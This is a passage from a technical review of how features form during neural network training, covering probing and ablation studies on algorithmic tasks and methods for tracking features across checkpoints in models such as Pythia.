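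Ablations at an intermediate checkpoint give stronger evidence. The transformers of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan answer unseen pairs correctly when everything except eight frequencies is removed, so those frequencies already contain a working solution at that checkpoint. This doesn't show that the final network depends on that particular solution, because training might have built another one just as quickly if it had been missing.

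Most existing interventions change too many things at once to settle this. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with less weight decay take much longer to generalise, but weight decay affects both the growth of the circuit and the removal of the memorised solution. Ding and colleagues came closer. They started an MLP with only the two circles that would eventually be strongest, and it reached a low loss sooner. But this also removed all the competing circles, so the lack of competition may explain the faster training.

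A sharper test would use a checkpoint in the middle of the plateau, such as epoch 5,000 of the standard run, and continue training from several copies:

1. In one copy, delete the five key frequencies from the embedding.
2. In a second copy, delete other frequencies with the same total size.
3. Leave a third copy unchanged.
4. Check that the first two copies still fit the training pairs about equally well, then train all of them to the end.

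If the structure built up since epoch 1,400 leads to generalisation, the copy without it should generalise up to 3,600 epochs late, the time the structure took to build, and the second copy should generalise roughly on time. If all the copies generalise together, the early structure made no difference. The researcher would also have to record which frequencies each copy ends with, because networks can relearn deleted ones. Strengthening the key frequencies instead of deleting them should bring generalisation forward.

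Kumar and Sankaranarayanan could test more directly whether a feature is present but unused by installing the refitted output layer at update 6,500 and letting training continue. The network would generalise at once, by construction. If it kept generalising, the hidden layer was already good enough at update 6,500 and only the output layer still had to be learned. If accuracy fell and did not recover until about update 10,000, the hidden features at update 6,500 were not yet good enough to support a solution that survives further training.

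## The order in which features form in tasks with several steps

In modular addition, a network can use a feature for frequency 14 without one for frequency 35, so the task doesn't determine which forms first. Other tasks have steps that depend on earlier ones. When adding two binary numbers on paper, one needs the carry from one column to finish the next, so one might expect a network to develop a feature for the carry before any feature that depends on it.

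The order can also come from the data or from chance, because some features reduce the loss on more training examples than others, and some start out stronger in the random initial weights. In principle, researchers can distinguish these causes by training the model repeatedly. An order set by the task should appear in every run, one set by the data should change with the mix of examples, and one set by chance should change with the seed.

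### Ten tasks with a long flat loss

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks for which textbooks give an algorithm:

- Three tasks on bits: addition, multiplication, and "majority of majorities" (split a string into four groups, take the majority in each, then the majority of the results).
- Five tasks on graphs: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting and minimum spanning tree.
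- Two tasks on sequences: maximum subarray (find the stretch of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum) and activity selection (choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible).

The network reads each problem as a series of tokens and writes the answer one token at a time. Only the answer counts towards the loss. No training example appears twice, so memorisation can't explain a flat loss, though it can in grokking. Naidu and colleagues trained 18,544 networks with different sizes and settings, on budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (10¹⁶ for multiplication), and compared the best network at each budget.

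In six of the tasks, the loss changed little over a wide range of budgets and then dropped steeply. Before the drop, the loss was almost flat for addition, majority of majorities, activity selection and maximum subarray, and fell slowly for multiplication and breadth-first search. The same pattern appeared within single training runs. It also depended on problem size, since maximum subarray showed a sudden drop only for inputs of more than 16 numbers.

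Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to see what happened during the flat stretch. A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. They trained probes for the quantities in the textbook algorithms, with a separate probe for every token position and layer, on 10,000 examples that the network hadn't trained on. For each position, they kept the probe with the lowest training loss across layers and tested it on 1,000 further examples. They repeated the procedure on networks with random weights as a baseline.

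Probes beat the baseline for some quantities before the task loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features, such as the carry in addition and multiplication, and the queue in breadth-first search (the vertices found but not yet visited). Loud features appear during or after the drop, such as the start times in activity selection, which the network has to match with finish times.

### Binary addition by hand

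The addition task puts the lowest bit first, so with four bits 6 is 0110 and 3 is 1100. Their sum, 9, is 10010.

| Column | Bit of 6 | Bit of 3 | Carry in | Answer bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | 0 | – |

Call the input bits in column i x_i and y_i, the answer bit z_i and the carry out c_i. After writing z_i, the network has to do three things:

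1. Find the carry c_i.
2. Fetch the next input bits, x_{i+1} and y_{i+1}.
3. Combine all three into the next answer bit, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$z_{i+1} = x_{i+1} + y_{i+1} + c_i \pmod 2$$

Only the third step has to develop after the other two. The carry doesn't depend on the next input bits, so the first two steps could develop in either order.

The formula also explains why the loss stays flat. The input bits are random, so a network that has the carry and only one of the two input bits still gets the answer bit right half the time, no better than guessing. The last answer bit is an exception because it equals the last carry. In 16-bit addition it is one of 17 bits, so a network with perfect carries and nothing else would lower its average loss per bit by only about 6%. Naidu and colleagues similarly attribute the flat period to such tasks being all-or-nothing.

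The last of the three quantities to form should therefore appear at the drop. In the probing results, the carry appears before the drop and x_{i+1} at or after it. Naidu and colleagues didn't probe y_{i+1}. This order may be surprising, because copying a bit is easier than working out a carry. The task's logic doesn't require it. The small reward for the last carry doesn't explain it either, because carries at early positions generally became readable first.

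The probe may also detect the carry before the network has computed it. While the network trains, its input includes the correct answer bits so far, so z_i is available when the network predicts z_{i+1}. The carry out of column i is 1 exactly when

$$x_i + y_i - z_i \ge 1$$

In column 3 of the example, the sum is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the carry is 1. In column 4, the sum is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and the carry is 0. A linear probe can compute this sum itself, so once attention has brought x_i and y_i to the right position, the probe can succeed even if no part of the network has combined the three bits. The random baseline doesn't rule out this possibility, because a network with random weights hasn't learned which bits to fetch.

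The same inequality lets the network compute each carry without working through the chain of earlier ones. In the pencil-and-paper method, each carry depends on the one before it, but here the previous answer bit already contains the information needed. A dependency between steps is a property of a particular algorithm, and the network may use a different one.

### What the ablations add

Like the refitted output layer of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Naidu and colleagues therefore removed the probe's direction from the activations. If the probe computes w·x + b from an activation vector x, the smallest change that leaves it undecided is

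$$x^* = x - \frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They made this change at every position with a probe and compared the loss of accuracy with the effect of removing a random direction.

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
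| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of first operand | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of first operand | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of first operand | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of first operand | −0.05 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 vertices | Queue | −43.6 |

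The result of 0.0 for 16-bit addition shows that the probe found a copy of the first operand's next bit that the network doesn't use. No network can add correctly without that bit, so this one must read it from another direction or another layer. This also helps explain the erratic numbers for the first operand, because the effect depends on whether the probe finds the copy that the network uses.

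The large effects of removing the carry are good evidence that solved networks rely on it, but they don't show that the carry mattered while it was quiet. Before the ablation, the 16-bit addition network had a loss of less than one billionth, according to Naidu and colleagues in a 2025 version of the paper, so it was well past the drop. The table doesn't show that the direction found during the flat stretch is the one the solved network uses. There is some evidence that the direction changes, since for many quiet features the probe's loss rose again at budgets beyond the drop, although it stayed below the baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may switch to another representation, but they didn't investigate this.

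### When the observed order departs from the algorithm

In the maximum subarray task, the observed order looks logical at first. The quiet feature is whether the previous number is negative, and the loud one is the largest sum M_i of any stretch ending at the current number k_i. The standard algorithm computes

$$M_i = k_i + \max(0, M_{i-1})$$

However, this requires the sign of the previous sum, not that of the previous number. In the sequence 5, −2, 4, the second number is negative, but the best sum ending there is 3, so the best stretch continues through it. The quiet feature is simpler than the loud one but is not a step towards it in this algorithm, which fits with the drop of only 4.1 points when the quiet feature is removed.

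In breadth-first search, the order in which features form departs further from the order of the algorithm's steps. The algorithm starts with one vertex and updates its queue after each visit, but during training, probes could read the queue at late positions before they could read it at early ones. A likely reason is that nearly every vertex has been found late in the search, so the queue consists of the vertices that the answer hasn't listed yet, and a network can find these without using the graph's edges. At early positions it needs the edges. The order still follows from the task in this case, but it depends on how hard the queue is to compute at each position rather than on the sequence of steps.

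The 2025 version of the paper reported that features don't always form in the order of the algorithm's dependencies, and that some pairs in which one feature depends on the other seem to emerge together. The published version leaves this finding out. Because the curves cover a limited number of budgets, two features can look simultaneous even if one formed slightly earlier.

### Clusters first, then a classifier

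In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) describe a clearer case in which one part of a network can develop only after another. Their task, sparse modular addition, is to sum the first five of 12 tokens modulo 2 or 3 and ignore the rest. The main model represents every token and every whole sequence as a point in a plane, so they could plot all its computations during training.

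The answer stays the same if the first five tokens change places or if the last seven change in any way. An ideal network uses both facts. It gives the first five positions the same position vector, and its attention ignores the rest. With p = 2 there are 4,096 possible sequences, but only the number of ones among the first five tokens matters, so all the sequences collapse into six clusters. For modulus p and k relevant tokens, the number of clusters is

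$$\binom{k+p-1}{k}$$

which is 21 for p = 3 and k = 5. Odonnat and colleagues call a circuit that produces such clusters a clustering head. The MLP then only has to assign each cluster to an answer. For p = 2, it has to separate the clusters with zero, two and four ones from those with one, three and five.

The loss typically fell in two drops. In one illustrated run, the sequences formed no visible pattern at epoch 244 but formed clear clusters by epoch 260, after the first drop. By epoch 340 the MLP classified some of the clusters correctly, and the second drop came around epoch 365 as it learned to classify the rest. All parts of the network trained together from the start, so the training procedure didn't impose this order. An MLP can't easily learn a boundary while the points it has to separate are still moving and still depend on irrelevant tokens.

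The circuits varied between networks. Some networks also attended to irrelevant tokens, but the next matrix mapped those tokens to nearly the same point, which removed their influence. Others had more clusters than necessary because they had learned the two invariances only partly, and a few grouped the sequences in unusual ways that still worked on unseen data. The task seems to determine the order of the two stages, but not what the first stage produces.

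Loss spikes, which are short jumps in the loss, also interrupted training. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, which examines the same circuits, attributes them to the high curvature of the normalisation layers. The model divides each embedding by its length, so a small update can move a short embedding's normalised point a long way. A sideways step of 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 by about half a degree, but a vector of length 0.02 by about 27 degrees. Such a move can temporarily break a working circuit. A feature can then seem to disappear for a few epochs, and anyone comparing widely spaced checkpoints could miss this or mistake it for a lasting change.

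### A count that forms together with the prediction

Quiet features appear before the network's predictions improve. A study of line breaks found the opposite. To break lines at a given width, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the computation in a finished language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku:

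1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get a character count, which it represents as a position along a curve in activation space (a one-dimensional manifold).
2. Attention heads twist this curve to estimate how far away the end of the line is.
3. The model arranges its estimates in perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates the cases that need a line break from the rest.

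*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average activations for each count form a helix, with two components that rotate and a third that rises almost steadily.

These finished models have a clear chain of quantities, but there is no record of how it formed during training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studied how such a count forms by training a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The model began to break lines accurately at the same time as its representations of the character counts became ordered along a curve. Removing the subspace that carries the count had no effect early in training. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the loss by increasing amounts and suppressed the predicted line breaks.

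Ablating the feature at several stages of training shows how its use changes, which the ablations of networks that have already solved the task can't show. The early result is weaker evidence than the later ones, though, because removing anything from a network that can't yet predict line breaks would do little harm.

The tasks themselves may explain the difference from binary addition. When the line width never changes, the count gives most of the information needed for the decision, so even a rough count should improve the predictions. In binary addition, a carry barely helps until the network also has both input bits. A feature should stay weak while the other features it needs to be useful are still missing.

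Chaudhari also found signs that the network was leaving a saddle point, a region where the loss is almost flat but falls in a few directions. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss surface temporarily curved downwards along one of them. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition, as in the theories of Saxe's and Kwon's groups.

### An order set by the data

None of these studies varied how often each step mattered. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses a task that requires several attention patterns, each covering a few particular positions. Transformers acquired the patterns one at a time, starting with the most statistically important. All the heads focused on that pattern at first, and individual heads later specialised in others. A simplified model described by differential equations reproduced these stages.

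As with broad and fine distinctions, the stronger pattern forms first, even when neither pattern depends on the other. The order in which features form is therefore weak evidence that one logically depends on another, unless the researcher also changes their strengths. If feature A still forms before feature B when the researcher makes B more useful than A, dependence explains the order better than strength does.

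### A proved curriculum

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove an order of learning for a task with many steps. Each problem gives a starting value and a list of actions, such as x₀ = 3, x₁ = x₀ + 2 and x₂ = x₁ + 5 on a clock with six hours. The network writes x₁ = 5 and then x₂ = 4. Writing out intermediate results, called chain-of-thought, keeps the chain of dependencies in the text. At each step, the network therefore needs only two skills, which are finding the right action and the latest value, and applying the action to the value.

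In the proof, attention finds the relevant information and the feed-forward layer (the MLP) applies it. The feed-forward layer learns first only because the training procedure requires it. Huang and colleagues first train this layer on one-step problems while keeping attention fixed, then fix the layer and train attention on problems of up to two steps. They separate the two skills to simplify the analysis, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would follow the same order.

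Within the first stage, the theory does derive an order. The layer has to learn every pair of an action g and a value y, which makes 36 pairs on the six-hour clock. For each pair, exactly one neuron comes to respond strongly. Let V be the strength of this response. While it is small, each training step increases it by at least an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,(b+V)^{q-1}$$

where η is the learning rate, b is a fixed bias and q is a large even number that describes the activation function. Growth accelerates even more steeply than in the equations of He and colleagues, so a small initial lead again becomes decisive. The pairs form one after another, ordered by how strongly their neurons responded to them in the random starting weights.

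As a neuron starts to respond to (g, y), it also starts to respond to pairs that share only g or only y. Training then cancels the response to these partial matches. In the end, the neuron's input is about B if both parts match, 0 if only one does and −B if neither does, where B is a large number. The network therefore has a lookup table with one neuron per pair, whereas the transformers of Nanda's group used a few circles for the whole addition table.

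All the pairs are equally common in the training data and none depends on another, so chance alone determines their order. The theorem doesn't cover data in which some pairs are more common than others, where frequency would presumably also affect the order.

The other assumptions are also far from ordinary training:

- The vocabulary is extremely large, and the number of values is at most its logarithm. With 100,000 tokens, that would be 11 values.
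- The token embeddings are perpendicular to one another and don't train.
- Only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix can change, and the whole matrix starts at zero.
- The network has one layer and no information about token positions, and the proof caps its output scores.

According to the theory, researchers should be able to use the starting weights to predict the order in which the pairs form, and they can check this in a small network.

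### How formation time varies with load and seed

Chance also affects whether and when a network acquires an ability. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured this for binding, the ability to remember which value belongs to which item in a text. They trained small transformers with 1.3 to 5 million parameters from scratch on examples that list K entities with a task assigned to each, followed by some distracting tokens and a query for one entity's task.

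The median number of steps until the ability formed grew as a power of K in two independent implementations:

$$t \approx 766\,K^{2.58} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \approx 667\,K^{2.12}$$

If every additional item required the same amount of training, the exponent would be 1. Doubling the number of items instead multiplies the training time by about 6 or 4.3, depending on the fit. The exact exponent is uncertain. In the second implementation, the median at K = 8 comes from only two runs, and leaving it out lowers the exponent to 1.7, or a factor of 3.2 per doubling.

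How often the ability emerged depended heavily on the seed. Across 24 seeds, the variance in the success rate was 9.05 times what would be expected if every run had the same chance of success. For example, if each seed had 16 runs and half of all runs succeeded, equal chances would typically put a seed's success rate about 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. Nine times the variance would put it about 38 points away. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that comparisons between training conditions should use the same seeds for each condition.

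They also warn that both fits include only the runs that succeeded within the training budget. Suppose every run succeeds at a low load but only 40% do at a high one. The median time of the successful runs at the high load is then the time by which 20% of all runs had succeeded, while the median for all runs lies beyond the budget. The fit would then understate how fast training time grows with load. It could instead overstate the growth if, for example, heavier loads received longer budgets and more of their runs finished. Correcting the fits would require knowing how many runs failed at each load and what budget each had.

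## How to match a feature at one checkpoint with a feature at another

A researcher has to recognise a feature at every checkpoint to say when it appeared or stopped changing. A frequency in modular addition has the same label throughout training, but a feature learned from a language model's activations has no fixed label to match it by.

### Why the network's own numbering isn't enough

Suppose that two neurons in an MLP trade places, each taking its input and output weights along. The network computes exactly what it did before. Directions have a similar freedom. If E holds the token embeddings as rows, W is the matrix that reads them, and R is any rotation, then

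$$(ER)(R^{\top}W) = EW$$

so rotating every embedding changes nothing as long as W turns too. (In a transformer, several matrices read and write the same vectors, so all of them have to turn together, and a normalisation layer in between can break the equality.)

This makes it meaningless to compare neuron 17 in one run with neuron 17 in another. Within a run the numbering does carry over, because each update changes the weights only slightly. But a feature can still move between neurons. For example, neuron 17 may lose frequency 14 while neuron 203 gains it.

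Normalisation layers can also make two checkpoints differ in their geometry without differing in what they compute. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition, describe this for language models in *Learning to Read Out*. The model multiplies each coordinate of its activations by a trained gain just before the readout, which is the matrix that produces the logits. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the readout changes the directions of the readout's rows but leaves every logit the same.

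### Direction, inputs and effect

Calling features at two checkpoints the same can mean that they have the same direction, activate on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the output.

| Criterion | How to measure it | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Angle between the two directions or planes | The direction starts to respond to other inputs |
| Inputs | Correlation between the two features' activations on a fixed set of inputs | Later layers start or stop using the feature |
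| Effect | Change in the output when one removes the feature | A different feature takes over the same job |

Two features can match on one of these criteria but not on another. If weight decay removes frequency 14 from a plane and frequency 35 later grows in the same plane, the two features share a direction but respond to different inputs. If the plane of frequency 14 rotates and the later layers adjust, the feature's direction changes while its inputs and effect stay the same.

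The effect can also change by itself. In a language model, a token's logit is the dot product of the final activation vector h and the token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints it changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h\cdot w + h\cdot\Delta w + \Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The first term comes from the change in the activations, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from both changing together. A plot of the logit over training shows only the sum of the three.

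He, Shen and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published 154 checkpoints of each model. By step 512 of training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. The feature therefore existed by step 512 if a feature is defined by the inputs that a direction in the activations distinguishes, but not if it is defined by its effect.

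They also decoded activations from an early checkpoint with a readout from a later one. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy on such sentences from 80% to 92.5%. But when they first rotated the final readout to fit the early one as closely as possible, accuracy dropped to 56.6%, so the gain depends on the coordinates the two readouts use. The result for ordinary text is more robust, because even after such an alignment, the step-1,000 readout predicted the next token from step-256 activations better than the step-256 readout did.

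Dating a feature by its effect can also give different results under training settings that barely change the final loss. In runs of a 31-million-parameter model, raising only the readout's learning rate from a quarter of its usual value to four times its usual value moved the median peak of the readout's features from step 128 to step 32. The gap between what the model's activations contained and what appeared in its output closed sooner, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 of each other. There was only one run per setting.

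Which criterion to use depends on the question. Checking whether a run has settled on frequency 14 requires matching features by the inputs that activate them. Features need to be matched by direction if a direction from an early checkpoint will be reused for an intervention on a later one, and by their effect on the output if the aim is to explain a change in behaviour.

### Following the plane of a known frequency

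When the task supplies the features, a researcher can look each one up at every checkpoint and measure how far it has moved. The real and imaginary parts of the Fourier coefficient F_k span the plane of frequency k. To compare the planes at checkpoints s and t:

1. At each checkpoint, turn the two parts into two perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same plane. Write them as the columns of a 128 × 2 matrix Q.
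2. Compute the 2 × 2 matrix $Q_s^{\top}Q_t$.
3. Take its singular values, which are the cosines of the two principal angles:

$$\cos\theta_1,\ \cos\theta_2 = \text{singular values of } Q_s^{\top}Q_t$$

The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to those within each plane. Both are zero only if the planes coincide. Tilting a plane by 60° about a line within it gives angles of 0° and 60°. Rotating the circle by 60° within its own plane leaves both angles at 0°, even though every token has moved and the later layers have to adjust. A researcher who cares about the tokens' positions should therefore also compare the phases of F_k.

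The angles between two unrelated planes in 128 dimensions are typically about 83° (a cosine of about 0.125). A plane that has turned by 60° is therefore still closer to its old position than an unrelated plane would typically be.

He, Shen and colleagues use the same idea for larger subspaces. For the k strongest directions of Pythia's readout, they compute a distance between neighbouring checkpoints that runs from 0 to 1:

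$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\sin^2\theta_1+\dots+\sin^2\theta_k}{k}}$$

The ten strongest directions moved most between steps 128 and 512. This shows when the layer as a whole changed, but it doesn't track any particular feature.

For the standard model, the method takes very little compute, since 56 frequencies at 500 checkpoints require only 28,000 small calculations. Its main weakness is sensitivity to noise. If half of a frequency's signal comes from a circle that never moves and half from what remains of the random starting weights, the measured plane turns by about 45° as weight decay removes the random half. Even when the signal is ten times the noise, the error can be about 18°. Rotation early in training, when the signals are weak, is therefore hard to interpret. The method also requires the right list of frequencies, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the features it identifies.

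### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Without a list from the task, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

and trains to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes the difference between the activations x and their reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most entries of f at zero. Row i of W_enc determines which inputs activate feature i, and column i of W_dec is the feature's direction.

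An SAE trained at a second checkpoint numbers its features afresh. To match them, one can run both checkpoints and their SAEs on the same inputs and calculate the correlation r(u, v) between every old feature u and every new feature v. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one assignment M with the largest total:

$$M^*=\arg\max_M\sum_{(u,v)\in M} r(u,v)$$

Pairs below a threshold don't count as matches. Any old feature left over has died, and any new one left over was born.

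Suppose that an early checkpoint has features A and B, a later one has X and Y, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Greedy matching and the Hungarian algorithm can give different results for the same networks and dictionaries. Greedy matching takes the most similar pair first. Here it matches A with X, which leaves B and Y with a similarity of 0.20, so B appears to have died and Y to have been born. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes total similarity. It matches A with Y and B with X, because their similarities add up to 1.65, while A–X and B–Y add up to only 1.10. Both A and B then appear to have survived.

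The optimal assignment may not reflect how the features changed during training. It matches A to Y although A is more similar to X. If the similarities are correlations, they also imply that A and B had a correlation of at least 0.53 with each other at the earlier checkpoint. Perhaps A and B merged into X while Y split off from A, but a one-to-one assignment can't represent merging or splitting. Checking for similar features within each checkpoint would at least flag such cases.

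Applying the threshold only after the assignment can cause another error. If the four similarities were 0.60, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.20, in the same order, the largest total would come from the two pairs at 0.45. Both fail the threshold, so the optimal method would count two deaths and two births where the greedy method would find one survivor. Setting every similarity below the threshold to zero before the assignment avoids this.

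Long chains of matches create a further problem, because every step may pass the test even though the first and last features have nothing in common. If the correlations between u and v and between v and w are both 0.9, the correlation between u and w can be as low as 0.62. If both are 0.5, it can be as low as −0.5.

Circles are especially awkward. An SAE whose activations can't be negative needs at least three directions to cover a plane, for example 120° apart. A second SAE might choose three directions halfway between them. The activations of neighbouring directions would then correlate by only 0.34, and the method would report three deaths and three births in a plane that hadn't moved. (Two SAEs can also disagree when they train on identical data with different seeds.)

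### The life histories of features in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues use this method in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They compared features on 20,000 tokens, with a threshold of 0.5. The SAEs take little compute to train, but the paper's figures imply that each was trained on only 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, while other studies use hundreds of millions.

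"Persistent carriers" are features that stay matched across at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model has 51 of them, 73% of which already existed by step 1,000. The larger model has 49, of which 59% existed by then.

The definition accounts for part of this early start. A feature that appears after step 40,000 can't be present at four of the six checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues require all six, every carrier necessarily exists at step 1,000. Their finding that features appear and disappear about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Features that come and go between two checkpoints go undetected, so longer intervals miss more turnover. If every feature were replaced once per interval, the rate per step would be 9 times lower in the second interval than in the first, and 30 times lower in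 the third.

The inputs a carrier responds to settle before its direction does. At step 1,000, its activations already correlate strongly with those at the end of training, but its direction is little closer to the final one than a random direction would be. Putting the directions from step 1,000 into the final SAEs raised the loss by 0.96 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger. This is at least as much as the increase from removing the carriers altogether, which was 0.90 and 0.52.

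The selection favours this result too, because a carrier must keep responding to similar inputs to count as one, but its direction can change. A fairer comparison would include features chosen for stable directions and measure how much their inputs changed.

To see whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed groups of features from all four layers at once. One comparison group had features that were equally broad in the hierarchy but less persistent, and the other had narrow features.

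| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad but less persistent features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The carriers matter most in both models, though in the smaller one the uncertainty ranges for the two broad groups overlap. According to the appendix, 19 of the smaller model's 51 carriers respond mostly to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, and similar debris from splitting text into tokens. Removing only these raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which respond to word endings, connectives and other recognisable patterns, raised it by 0.001. The experiment therefore supports an early, persistent and important group of features, but the important ones are mostly technical markers, and the more meaningful carriers seem dispensable.

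A classifier that used only activations at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time. That is too weak to identify the carriers, since only four of its 37 most likely candidates were correct.

The method can fail badly, as it did in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. The count fell because the layer's activations had shrunk to a small number of directions that this kind of SAE couldn't represent, not because the layer had lost 573 concepts. Using ten times as much training data hardly helped.

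### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the matching step with a method called SAE-Track. It trains an SAE at the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights. Feature 4,000 at one checkpoint then corresponds to feature 4,000 at the next.

The justification is that activations change little from one training step to the next. If G bounds the size of the gradient, L bounds how strongly the activations react to the weights, and η is the learning rate, then a step of plain gradient descent moves an activation vector by at most about

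$$\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert\le\eta LG$$

But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and over that gap the bound is 1,000 times as large. The method's success depends on how well the SAE can follow these larger jumps.

Starting each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE saves a lot of computation. In Xu and colleagues' Pythia-410M example, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. Over their 57 checkpoints, that adds up to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE needed 300 million.

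At the start of training, they found features that respond to a single token. Features for broader concepts formed gradually, as scattered activations came together. To measure this, they took the 25 inputs that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint and went back to see how similar the model's activations for those inputs had been earlier:

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_i^t)-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_{\text{random}})$$

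Here A_i^t contains the activations for the 25 inputs at checkpoint t, and the bars denote the average similarity over all pairs. This measure tracks the inputs instead of a direction. It can't find features that disappeared earlier in training, because the inputs are chosen at the end of training.

Their most interesting result is that many directions kept moving after the feature's meaning had settled, and became stable only late in training. This agrees with the life-history study, although here the researchers judged meaning by hand from the strongest activations, which can stay the same while weaker ones change. The SAE is also trained further at each checkpoint, so its directions might drift somewhat even if the language model did not change.

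A control run started from the final SAE and worked backwards through the checkpoints. Its overall curves for formation and direction looked similar to those of the forward run, which suggests that the trends don't result from the order in which the SAEs were trained. This doesn't show that an individual feature has the same history in both directions.

Features with the same number at two checkpoints aren't necessarily the same feature either. One feature at first responded to every use of the word "firm", including "hold firm", but by the end responded only when the word meant a company. SAE-Track treats it as one feature that became narrower, while a comparison of activations might report that one feature disappeared and another formed. Other features kept their number but changed their meaning completely. In one of the GPT-2 models tested, the activations briefly became almost identical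 for all inputs early in training, and the tracking became unstable. Xu and colleagues recommend the method for studying general dynamics and don't claim that it follows every feature strictly.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. It reads the activations a^t(x) that an input x produces at every checkpoint t, and combines them into one shared set of feature activations:

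$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}a^t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^t(x)=W^t_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^t$$

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, so a feature can have a different direction and strength at each one. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use the loss

$$\sum_t\lVert a^t(x)-\hat a^t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^t_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\big)$$

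where Ω is a penalty that favours few active features. If a feature doesn't exist yet at checkpoint t, a long decoder vector there harms the reconstruction and adds to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks that vector towards zero, and its length over the checkpoints gives a history of the feature's strength.

Only the shape of this curve is meaningful, because doubling a feature's activations and halving all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. Researchers therefore usually divide the curve by its maximum.

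Because a crosscoder shares activations across checkpoints, it represents features at different checkpoints as the same feature only if they respond to the same inputs in the same proportions, though their directions can differ. If the "firm" feature comes to respond to fewer inputs, a crosscoder would have to represent it as two features, with one fading as the other grows.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. Feature directions also changed most around then, and a feature's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. They turned more gradually afterward.

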